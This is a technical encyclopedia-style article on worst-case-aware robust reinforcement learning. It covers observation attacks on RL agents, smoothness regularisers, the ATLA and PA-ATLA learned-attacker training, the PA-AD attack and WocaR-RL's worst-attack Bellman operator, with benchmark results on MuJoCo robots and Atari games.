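# Worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning: optimising the worst-case return without training an attacker

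## Perturbed observations and the worst-case return

Worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning is a group of methods for training agents to keep performing well when an attacker or sensor error distorts what they observe. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and very small changes in its input can sharply change its output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, attacked an agent that won every game of Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, 21–0. When they shifted the pixels by at most one part in 255, it lost every game by the same margin.

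Worst-case-aware methods estimate the lowest return that an attacker of limited strength could force on an agent, and train the agent to raise it. The main alternative is adversarial training, in which a second learner attacks the agent during training. This requires many extra interactions with the environment.

### Policies, returns and critics

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it puts all the probability in each state on one action. It is stationary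 if it stays the same at every time step.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, $G=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Each obeys a Bellman equation, which splits the long run into one step and everything after it:

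$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,s'\sim P}\big[R(s,a)+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

Learning algorithms use these equations to train a network. Given one recorded step, they move the network's estimate for the current state towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. A network that learns $V$ or $Q$ this way is called a critic.

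Three algorithms recur in the work on perturbed observations. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns $Q$ for a finite list of actions and takes the action with the highest value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a policy network directly, using a critic to identify which actions turned out better than expected, and clips each update so that the new policy stays close to the old one. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy network and a $Q$ critic together, and adds a bonus for keeping the actions random. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), value-based methods such as DQN generally do best with discrete actions, while policy-based methods handle continuous actions naturally.

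PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from experience that the current policy has just gathered. DQN and SAC are off-policy and reuse stored experience from earlier policies. This difference affects how much training an agent needs, which researchers measure in environment steps, the number of interactions with the environment. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained SAC agents for simulated robots in 0.5 to 3 million steps, whereas most PPO agents needed 5 to 10 million.

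### The state-adversarial MDP

According to Wu and colleagues, an attacker can interfere with a reinforcement-learning system's environment, observations, rewards, actions or policy. An observation attack changes only what the agent sees. For example, a car with a faulty GPS reading plans its route from the wrong position, but the road and the wall beside it stay where they are.

Zhang and colleagues gave this setting its standard form, the state-adversarial MDP. At each step the environment is in a true state $s$. The attacker, a function $\nu$, shows the agent another state $\nu(s)$, and the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s))$. The environment then moves, and pays the reward, according to the true state $s$ and that action. The attacker must choose from a permitted set $B(s)$, in practice almost always a ball around the true state:

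$$B(s)=\{\hat s:\ \|\hat s-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}$$

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm used here, the attacker may shift every coordinate of the observation at once, each by at most the attack radius $\epsilon$. The natural return is what the agent collects when its observations are unperturbed, and the worst-case return is the lowest expected return of a fixed policy over all permitted $\nu$.

Two older models resemble the perturbed-observation setting, but neither includes an adversary who chooses the observation errors. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state and the adversary alters the environment's dynamics, which suits problems such as a change in a robot's mass. In a partially observable MDP, the observations are noisy, but the noise follows fixed probabilities, so the model cannot represent an attacker who studies the policy and chooses the most damaging error.

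### The attacker's own decision problem

When the agent's policy is fixed, as it is after training, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. Its states are the true states, its actions are the observations the attacker may show, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent's policy becomes part of the environment, so if the attacker shows $\hat s$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)P(s'\mid s,a)$.

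Zhang and colleagues used this equivalence to carry over the standard theory. A best attacker exists, it can be deterministic, and it is the best in every state at once. The agent's value under that attacker, $\tilde V_\pi$, satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

$$\tilde V_\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V_\pi(s')\big]$$

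The right-hand side is a contraction, meaning that each application multiplies the largest gap between any two value functions by at most $\gamma$. Applying it repeatedly to any initial guess therefore converges to the worst-case value. The minimum covers both the immediate reward and the value of the next state, so the best attacker may accept a harmless step now to steer the agent somewhere dangerous later.

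Solving this equation is easy for a small table of states but infeasible for a robot or a video game, where the transition probabilities are unknown and the ball $B(s)$ contains too many observations to try. One alternative is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning. WocaR-RL instead rewrites the equation over the actions an attacker could induce and estimates its solution from ordinary experience.

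### Why a best policy may not exist

Finding the best attacker for a given policy is thus a familiar problem. Finding the best policy against its own best attacker is harder, and Zhang and colleagues proved that it sometimes has no solution. Their example has three states in a ring and two actions, "stay" and "move on". The agent earns 1 for moving on from the first state, 1 for staying in the second or third, and nothing otherwise. The attacker may show the agent any of the three states at any time, and $\gamma$ is 0.99.

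| Policy | Worst-case value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a fair coin in every state | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the first row is optimal without an attacker, with a value of 100 from every state. Under attack its value falls to zero, because the attacker can always show it a state that calls for the wrong action. The coin-tossing policy loses no value under attack, because its action probabilities are the same whatever state it is shown.

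Always staying earns a reward at every step from states 2 and 3, so a policy that is optimal in every state would have to do as well there. The agent would have to stay whenever it observes state 2 or 3, and also whenever it observes state 1, since the attacker can show it state 1 when it is actually in state 2 or 3. But always staying earns nothing from state 1, where the coin-tossing policy earns 50. So no stationary policy, deterministic or random, is optimal in every state.

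The difficulty comes from requiring one policy to have the best value in every state at once. In a finite problem, some policy does have the best worst-case value when averaged over a given distribution of starting states, and training algorithms in effect try to maximise an average of this kind. Zhang and colleagues suggested using a different definition of optimality, or policies that remember past observations.

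### Smoothness as a defence

Early defences borrowed adversarial training from image classification and trained agents on attacked observations, but the results were poor. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a PPO agent for a one-legged hopping robot during half of its training steps, its natural return was 174, compared with about 3,170 for ordinary PPO.

Their alternative rests on a bound. If the policy hardly changes when its observation changes, an attacker has little to work with:

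$$\max_s\big\{V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_\pi(s)\big\}\ \le\ \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical action distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and $\alpha=2\big[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big]\max|R|$. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but two returns can differ by at most 200 times the largest reward. The inequality is therefore informative only when no perturbation shifts more than about one per cent of the policy's probability. It is more useful as support for the method's general direction than as a prediction of any agent's actual loss.

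The method, SA-PPO for PPO agents, adds a smoothness regulariser to the training loss, a penalty on how far the policy's output can move inside the ball. A PPO policy for a robot usually outputs the mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ of a Gaussian distribution over actions with covariance $\Sigma$, and the penalty becomes

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_s\ \max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu_\theta(\hat s)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)$$

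with the sum running over the states the agent visited. For DQN the aim is to keep the top action on top. Let $a^*$ be the best action at the true state, and let $m_\theta(\hat s)$ be its lead in $Q$-value over the runner-up when the agent sees $\hat s$ (negative if another action has overtaken it). SA-DQN's penalty is then

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{DQN}}(\theta)=-\sum_s\min\Big\{c,\ \min_{\hat s\in B(s)}m_\theta(\hat s)\Big\}$$

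which stops falling once the lead is at least a small margin $c$ throughout the ball.

Both formulas depend on the worst observation in the ball, which can be handled in two ways. Gradient search with added noise finds a bad perturbation but may miss the worst one. A convex relaxation passes the whole ball through the network layer by layer and returns guaranteed but usually loose bounds on the output, so training minimises an upper bound on the true penalty. The guarantee did not always produce a better agent. When Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO on three robots, noisy search gave the higher return under attack on all of them. In the Atari game RoadRunner, however, the relaxation scored about 44,700 under attack, compared with 20,400 for gradient search.

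Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, built the bounds into the loss itself. Their method, RADIAL, minimises $\kappa\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{nom}}+(1-\kappa)\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$, a weighted mix of the ordinary loss and an adversarial one. For DQN the adversarial part is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y \max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)\cdot\max\big(0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y,\epsilon)-\underline{Q}(s,a,\epsilon)+\eta\big)\Big]$$

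where $a$ is the action taken, $y$ runs over the alternatives, the bars mark upper and lower bounds over the ball, and $\eta$ is a margin equal to half the difference in value. Take an action worth 10 whose lower bound is 8. An alternative worth 4 with an upper bound of 7 adds $6\times(7-8+3)=12$ to the loss. An alternative worth 9.9 with an upper bound of 11 overlaps far more, yet adds only about 0.3, because confusing two nearly equal actions costs almost nothing.

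This overlap penalty requires a finite list of actions, so for continuous control RADIAL minimises an upper bound on the perturbed PPO loss. This raises the lowest probability of actions that turned out well and reduces the highest probability of those that turned out badly. RADIAL-DQN took 17 hours to train, compared with 35 for SA-DQN. A later curriculum method, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), started from the overlap loss.

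### Benchmarks and test attacks

Most of the literature measures robustness on the same eight tasks. In four of them, the agent controls a robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo by applying continuous joint forces. In the other four, it plays Atari games from the screen image, using a small set of discrete actions.

| Environment | Task | Observation | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One-legged robot hops forward | 11 numbers | 0.075 |
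| Walker2d | Two-legged robot walks forward | 17 numbers | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | Flat two-legged robot runs forward | 17 numbers | 0.15 |
| Ant | Four-legged robot runs forward | 111 numbers | 0.15 |
| Pong, Freeway, BankHeist, RoadRunner | Arcade games | Pixels | 1/255 or 3/255 |

The radii for the robots apply to rescaled sensor readings, and those for the games apply to pixel values between 0 and 1. Published scores are undiscounted sums of reward over an episode. Their scales differ widely. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, good Freeway agents score in the low thirties, and good RoadRunner agents score above 40,000.

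Since nobody can compute the true worst case for these tasks, researchers run a set of standard attacks and report the score under each:

- **Random noise** draws the perturbation at random from the ball.
- **Maximal action difference (MAD)** looks for the observation that moves the policy's action distribution furthest from the one at the true state.
- **Projected gradient descent (PGD)** takes repeated gradient steps inside the ball, against DQN to push the agent off its preferred action, and against PPO or SAC to lower a critic's estimate of value.
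- **MinBest** minimises the probability of the action the agent would otherwise have preferred.
- **Robust Sarsa** trains a fresh critic on the finished policy and looks for the observation whose resulting action that critic rates lowest.

An agent's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary PPO agent on Hopper had a return of 2,915 under random noise, 1,505 under MAD and 779 under Robust Sarsa. None of these three attacks plans a sequence of perturbations, and neither do MinBest and PGD. MAD, MinBest and PGD (when used against DQN) also ignore rewards, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that PGD occasionally raised scores, since a different action is sometimes a better one. Robust Sarsa uses estimates of long-run value, but its critic learns from episodes without attacks, so the estimates are for an attack that stops after one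 step. Apart from sampling noise, a score under any of these attacks is an upper limit on the worst-case return.

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed a harsher check for discrete actions, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, it uses bounds on the network's outputs to list the actions an attacker might induce, then takes the one with the lowest estimated value. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored about 44,300 under PGD at radius 1/255 and zero on this measure, while RADIAL-DQN scored above 44,000 on both. Loose bounds can add actions that no real attack would produce, so the zero may overstate SA-DQN's weakness.

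### Two routes home

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which introduced WocaR-RL, argues against relying on smoothness alone. A drawing in the paper shows an agent walking home past some rocks and a bomb. Two policies get the agent home safely when nobody interferes, but one keeps it well away from the bomb and the other takes it close by. A small deflection does little harm under the first policy but sends the agent into the bomb under the second.

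Neither part of a smoothness-trained loss separates these policies. Their natural returns are similar, so the ordinary reward term does not favour the wide route. The regulariser measures how far the action moves, so a given deflection counts the same next to a bomb as in an open field. Perfect smoothness would solve the problem, but an agent that steers by its observations must remain somewhat sensitive to them. RADIAL-DQN partly avoids this criticism because it weights each possible wrong action by how much it lowers the return. However, it estimates that loss from the natural $Q$, which does not account for the further errors a persistent attacker would cause. Nakanishi and colleagues make the same point with two bridges over a valley, one short and narrow, the other long and wide. In fog, the longer one may be the better choice.

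Results in several tasks support this argument. On RoadRunner at radius 3/255, Liang and colleagues found that RADIAL-DQN scored 38,576 under PGD, 8,476 under MinBest and 1,290 under an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Their SA-PPO agent for Ant scored 4,662 under MAD and −1,296 under the learned attacker. An agent trained to keep its actions steady will look strong against MAD in particular, because MAD searches for large changes in the agent's actions, which the regulariser penalises during training.

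The regulariser does not always fail. Nakanishi and colleagues re-tested it in 2025 and reported each agent's lowest score across all their attacks, including learned ones. With PPO on Walker2d, that score was 281, compared with 4,305 under MAD. With SAC on Walker2d it was 5,180, the highest of the ten methods compared, and with PPO on Ant it was 3,196, again the highest. The Ant result is hard to reconcile with the −1,296 reported in 2022. The two groups trained and tuned their own agents and attackers, and each re-test figure comes from a single agent, the median of several training runs, over twenty episodes. Smoothness can evidently be enough on some robots, but good scores under the heuristic attacks are not enough to identify them.

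Later work therefore accounted for long-run consequences during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), from the group behind the state-adversarial MDP, trained the attacker as a second reinforcement-learning agent. Liang and colleagues replaced that attacker with an extra critic in 2022, and Nakanishi and colleagues extended the search for a less compute-intensive substitute to SAC in 2025.

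## Training against a learned attacker: ATLA and PA-ATLA

The most direct way to prepare an agent for an attacker that plans ahead is to train such an attacker by reinforcement learning and then train the agent against it. Zhang and colleagues used this idea in alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which they introduced in 2021 in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*.

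To isolate a weakness that smoothing cannot fix, they built a small grid with a target and several traps, and gave the agent a lookup table instead of a network. The attacker could only make the agent believe it was in a neighbouring cell. Without interference the agent walked straight to the target, but the best attacker repeatedly drove it into a trap. The agent had no network to smooth, so the weakness lay in its route.

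### SA-RL: learning the attack

The learned attack from the 2021 paper is now usually called SA-RL. It solves the attacker's own decision problem while the agent's policy stays fixed:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation $\Delta$.
2. The algorithm clips $s+\Delta$ to the permitted ball, which gives the false observation $\hat s$.
3. The agent acts on $\hat s$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
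4. The attacker records $(s,\Delta,-r,s')$, and PPO updates its network to collect more of this reversed reward.

SA-RL needs no access to the agent's network, because it treats the agent as part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ordinary PPO agents. Robust Sarsa, the strongest earlier attack, cut the return from 5,687 to 268 on Ant and from 7,117 to 489 on HalfCheetah, which nearly stopped the robots. SA-RL made the robots run backwards, which lowered the returns to −872 and −660.

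To get these results, the group trained between 100 and 200 attackers with different settings for each agent and reported the most damaging one. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), Sun, Zheng and colleagues tried 216 settings of SA-RL on a Walker2d agent with a natural return of about 4,470. Only one setting pushed the return below 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. A badly tuned attacker is therefore poorly suited to both testing and training an agent.

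### The max-min game

Write $J(\pi,\nu)$ for the agent's expected return when it follows policy $\pi$ and the attacker follows $\nu$. Training aims at

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\pi,\nu)$$

where $\nu$ ranges over the attackers that stay within the attack radius. The inner minimum is the worst-case return of $\pi$. ATLA approaches the problem by turns:

$$\nu\leftarrow\arg\min_{\nu}J(\pi_{\text{fixed}},\nu),\qquad \pi\leftarrow\arg\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\nu_{\text{fixed}})$$

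The algorithm freezes the agent and trains the attacker, then freezes the attacker and trains the agent, and repeats. In the published experiments each turn lasted a single PPO update, so the agent always faced an only partly trained attacker that improved alongside it.

The agent's turn is harder than the attacker's because several true states can now produce the same observation. The agent therefore faces a partially observable problem, in which past observations help to reveal the true state. In the grid example, a solver for such problems found a controller with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward under attack. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step.

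The table gives each agent's lowest return across six kinds of attack, including SA-RL. For each entry, the group trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| SA-PPO (smoothness) | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA without memory | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
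| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

The clearest evidence that a learned attacker helps is that, among agents with memory but no regulariser, training against one raised the worst score on all four robots, by more than 3,000 on HalfCheetah. Without memory, ATLA had a lower worst score than the smoothness-regularised SA-PPO on every robot, although the paper's text describes ATLA as ahead on Hopper and Walker2d. Combining the attacker, memory and smoothness gave the best worst score on all four robots, and on HalfCheetah it also gave a much higher natural return than SA-PPO, 6,157 against 3,632. However, the experiments did not include an agent with memory and smoothness but no attacker, so it is unknown how much the attacker contributed to the combination's lead.

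Zhang and colleagues strengthened SA-PPO's smoothness regulariser step by step on Hopper, but no setting matched ATLA under attack, and the strongest one cut the natural return to 1,436.

### PA-AD: choosing the action first

SA-RL has to choose a complete false observation at every step, which in an Atari game means a value for every pixel. But the attack affects the return only through the action it induces, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. Many perturbations of the image therefore have exactly the same effect, and SA-RL mostly searches among them.

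Sun and colleagues removed this redundancy with policy adversarial actor director (PA-AD), which splits the attacker in two. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, selects how the agent's behaviour should change. An "actor" then uses the gradients of the agent's network, rather than reinforcement learning, to find an observation that produces the change.

If the agent always takes its top-ranked action from a finite list, the director simply names a target action $\hat a$. The actor looks for the observation that gives this action the largest lead over its rivals:

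$$g(\hat a,s)=\arg\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a\mid\tilde s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\Big]$$

Sometimes no permitted observation makes the target action the agent's top choice. The agent then does something else, and the director learns from the resulting reward whether the attempt was worth making. For a robot, the director outputs a vector of forces for the joints, and the actor brings the agent's output as close to that vector as possible.

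When the agent's policy is stochastic, the director picks a direction, which is a set of changes to the action probabilities that sum to zero. The actor then pushes the policy as far in that direction as the attack radius allows. Sun and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal attacker that only makes pushes of this maximum size. Changing the policy in one state along a fixed direction changes the value monotonically, so if a small push lowers the value, a larger push in the same direction lowers it at least as much.

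PA-AD was a much stronger attack than SA-RL on images. In Pong, with a radius of 0.0002, about a twentieth of the usual 1/255, an ordinary DQN agent still scored 20 under SA-RL. Under PA-AD, with the same number of training steps, it scored −21, the lowest possible score. In RoadRunner, the agent scored 43,615 under SA-RL and zero under PA-AD. PA-AD was also stronger in MountainCar, where the state has only two numbers but rewards are sparse. SA-RL reduced the return to −128, while PA-AD reduced it to −199, just above the minimum of −200.

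PA-AD requires access to the agent's network, but this is not an obstacle in adversarial training, where the same person trains both the agent and the attacker. Its actor solves the inner search only approximately, so the proof that the attack is optimal does not fully apply to the implementation. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL remained the stronger attack on an ordinary PPO agent.

### PA-ATLA

PA-ATLA is ATLA with PA-AD as the attacker. Sun and colleagues compared it with SA-PPO and the strongest version of ATLA, which uses memory and smoothness. The table shows each method's lowest score across five attacks, which now include PA-AD.

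| Robot | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 856 | 1,232 | 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 1,042 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,512 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
| Ant | −1,296 | 220 | 2,986 |

The new attack, PA-AD, exposed weaknesses that SA-RL had not. ATLA's lead over smoothness regularisation on HalfCheetah shrank from about 1,800 points to 64, and its worst score on Ant fell from 3,765 to 220. PA-ATLA was much more robust, with little loss of natural return. It also learned faster, scoring 2,403 under PA-AD after half the usual training on Ant, compared with −18 for ATLA.

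There is less evidence for image inputs. Sun and colleagues trained PA-ATLA on one Atari game, BankHeist, using A2C, an on-policy actor-critic algorithm. Under PA-AD attacks of radius 3/255, the agent scored 757, compared with 644 for a smoothness-trained agent and 284 for an ordinary one. Scores varied by well over 100 points from episode to episode, so the 113-point lead over the smoothness-trained agent is modest.

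### Why the attacker needs fresh data

Off-policy algorithms can reuse a stored step $(s,a,r,s')$ because $P(s'\mid s,a)$ depends only on the environment, whichever policy chose the action. An SA-RL attacker's record has the false observation $\hat s$ in place of the action, so the probability of the next state also depends on how the agent responds to $\hat s$. The agent may respond differently to the same $\hat s$ after its next update, so the attacker's old records can go out of date. PA-AD's director has the same problem, because the actions it can induce change with the agent. The agent's records can also go out of date, since the observations in them came from earlier attackers.

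Each learner therefore needs a new batch of experience after the other's update. If the two take equal turns, half of all environment steps go to training the attacker, which isn't needed after training. Liang and colleagues and Nakanishi and colleagues both say this doubles the number of samples required. The agent may also need longer to learn. Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA for 5 million steps on the three smaller robots, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO.

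The same dependence limited ATLA and PA-ATLA to on-policy algorithms such as PPO and A2C. An attacker trained this way cannot safely use the stored experience that DQN and SAC rely on. Nakanishi and colleagues built a hybrid for comparison, with an off-policy SAC agent and an on-policy PPO attacker, but the attacker still needed millions of steps of its own.

The problem comes from treating the false observation as the attacker's action. The record of true state, executed action and reward stays valid. Anyone with access to the current policy can also compute which actions it would now take in response to a given false observation, without another step in the environment.

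### Cycles and familiar opponents

Alternating between training the agent and training the attacker may not solve the max-min problem, even with unlimited data. The three-state ring that Zhang and colleagues used in 2020 is a simple example. If training starts with an agent that moves on when it sees state 1 and stays when it sees state 2 or 3, one optimal attacker shows it state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. This attack reduces the agent's value from 100 to zero.

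If we freeze that attacker and retrain the agent, the agent's best response is to reverse its reactions to the first two observations, staying when it sees 1 and moving on when it sees 2. This restores the value to 100. The attacker can then defeat the new policy by showing state 1 when the true state is 1, and state 2 otherwise. The agent's best response to this attack is its original policy, so the cycle starts again. The agent never learns the coin-tossing policy, which guarantees 50.

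ATLA's short turns make such complete reversals less likely, but they don't guarantee that the learners will settle at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side gains by changing alone. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that this equilibrium is often a sharp saddle point, which the learners reach only if they progress at carefully balanced rates. Zhang and colleagues reported that training converged reliably on their robots, but their Walker2d agent's score under Robust Sarsa fell from 1,744 to 739 between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through training, then rose to 3,239.

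Recent work in other fields has met the same difficulty. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) compares several ways of training a wind-farm controller together with an adversary that corrupts its sensors, and concludes that probably none of them would ever converge. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) reports that an attacker and a detector did not converge when each trained fully against a frozen opponent.

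*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves convergence for a related game between a driving agent and a generator of dangerous traffic, with a penalty that keeps the generator close to a reference model. The proof covers an idealised version, in which the alternating updates are a contraction and converge to a Nash equilibrium. But the driving agent in that game sees the true state, unlike an agent under observation attack.

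The agent may also learn to beat only one kind of opponent. Sun and colleagues found signs of this in their results. On all four robots, ATLA agents did slightly better than PA-ATLA agents under SA-RL, the attack the ATLA agents had trained against, but much worse under PA-AD. Liang and colleagues noticed that a PA-ATLA agent for Walker2d had learned to hop on one leg, and suggested that it had overfitted to its attacker.

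Studies of opponents that act on the environment rather than the observations found the same effect in a stronger form. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), agents trained against a single adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against three adversaries held up against all of them. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, likewise found in two simple environments that a larger population of opponents made an agent harder to exploit. Using more attackers in ATLA would add to its main burden, data collection, because each extra attacker needs fresh data.

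### The case for a real attacker

The strongest argument for a trained attacker is that its attacks are real. Each false observation lies within the permitted ball, and the recorded action is the agent's actual response to it. If the return collapses, the attack has exposed a weakness in the agent, and training on that experience addresses it directly.

A method that works from bounds cannot guarantee this, since a convex relaxation usually allows some actions that the attacker could not induce. Suppose a network computes the same quantity twice, as $h_1=h_2=x$, and outputs the action $h_1-h_2$, which is always zero. If $x$ can vary between −1 and 1, the simplest relaxation, which bounds each unit separately, bounds the action between −2 and 2. Better relaxations would remove the error here, but in deep networks the bounds usually remain somewhat loose. An agent trained on such bounds may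 give up reward to guard against actions that no observation could produce.

The two approaches err in opposite directions. Let $V_\pi^{\nu}$ be the agent's value under some trained attacker $\nu$, and $V_\pi^{\text{relax}}$ the value when the attacker may force any action in the relaxed set. If both are exact, then

$$V_\pi^{\text{relax}}(s)\ \le\ \tilde V_\pi(s)\ \le\ V_\pi^{\nu}(s)$$

with the true worst-case value $\tilde V_\pi$ in between. Liang and colleagues therefore object that an attacker that has not fully converged makes the agent look safer than it is. ATLA's fall on Ant when PA-AD arrived supports them. The defenders can answer that a low bound may say more about the relaxation than about the agent. In practice both values come from trained networks, which add errors of their own.

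SA-RL's trained attacker also works with any agent architecture, because it only has to run the agent. This includes policies with memory, for which Zhang and colleagues found that convex relaxations take a lot of computation. A learned attacker keeps adapting as the agent improves. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that a language model trained to resist harmful prompts became more robust when its attacker kept learning than when the attacker stayed fixed.

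## WocaR-RL: estimating the worst-case return from ordinary experience

WocaR-RL replaces the co-trained attacker with a calculation. Like PA-AD, it relies on the fact that an observation attack affects the outcome only through the action it induces. Liang and colleagues use the agent's own network to compute which actions an attacker could induce, and its normal training data to estimate what each action leads to, without running any attacks in the environment. An early form of the idea appeared in a 2021 workshop abstract, *Efficiently Improving the Robustness of RL Agents against Strongest Adversaries*.

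### The reachable action set

Let $\pi(s)$ be the single action that the finished agent takes when it observes $s$. The reachable action set contains every action the agent could take in state $s$ when an attacker chooses its observation from the permitted ball $B(s)$:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,\pi)=\{a\in A:\ \pi(\hat s)=a\ \text{for some}\ \hat s\in B(s)\}$$

Suppose a car brakes when its sensor shows an obstacle less than 20 metres away and otherwise keeps going, and an attacker can shift the reading by up to one metre. If the obstacle is 20.5 metres away, the attacker can induce either action. If it is 30 metres away, the car keeps going whatever the attacker does. The set of actions the attacker can induce depends on the state, the attack radius and the policy, so it changes as training changes the policy.

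This set simplifies the worst-case Bellman equation of the state-adversarial MDP, which has a minimum over false observations. If the policy is deterministic, two observations that induce the same action have exactly the same effect, and the minimum can run over actions instead:

$$\tilde V_\pi(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\underline{Q}^{\pi}(s,\pi(\hat s))=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,\pi)}\underline{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)$$

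Here $\underline{Q}^{\pi}(s,a)$, the worst-attack action value, is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the best attacker controls its observations from the next state onwards. In an Atari game, the minimum on the right covers at most 18 action values, whereas the one on the left covers every permitted image.

### The worst-attack Bellman operator

To compute $\underline{Q}^{\pi}$, Liang and colleagues defined the worst-attack Bellman operator, a rule that turns one table of action values into another:

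$$(\underline{\mathcal{T}}^{\pi}Q)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s',\pi)}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The new value of an action is its reward plus the discounted minimum value among the actions an attacker could induce at the next state. The ordinary operator for evaluating a policy uses $Q(s',\pi(s'))$ instead of this minimum, and DQN's uses the maximum over all actions. The operator for robust MDPs also takes a minimum, but over possible environments, which do not depend on the agent's policy.

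The operator is a contraction. To see why, take any two tables $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and let $D$ be the largest difference between them. When the operator updates both, the rewards cancel, which leaves the difference between the two minima at the next state. Let $a_2$ be the reachable action with the lowest value in $Q_2$. Then

$$\min_{a'}Q_1(s',a')\ \le\ Q_1(s',a_2)\ \le\ Q_2(s',a_2)+D\ =\ \min_{a'}Q_2(s',a')+D$$

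The same argument with the tables exchanged shows that the minima differ by at most $D$. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, and the discount multiplies it by $\gamma$. Hence

$$\big\|\underline{\mathcal{T}}^{\pi}Q_1-\underline{\mathcal{T}}^{\pi}Q_2\big\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|Q_1-Q_2\|_\infty$$

The operator therefore has exactly one fixed point, a table that it leaves unchanged, and repeated application converges to that table from any starting table. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 460 applications reduce the initial error by a factor of 100. The proof requires both minima to range over the same set, so it holds only while the policy is fixed. During training the policy keeps changing, and the fixed point changes with it.

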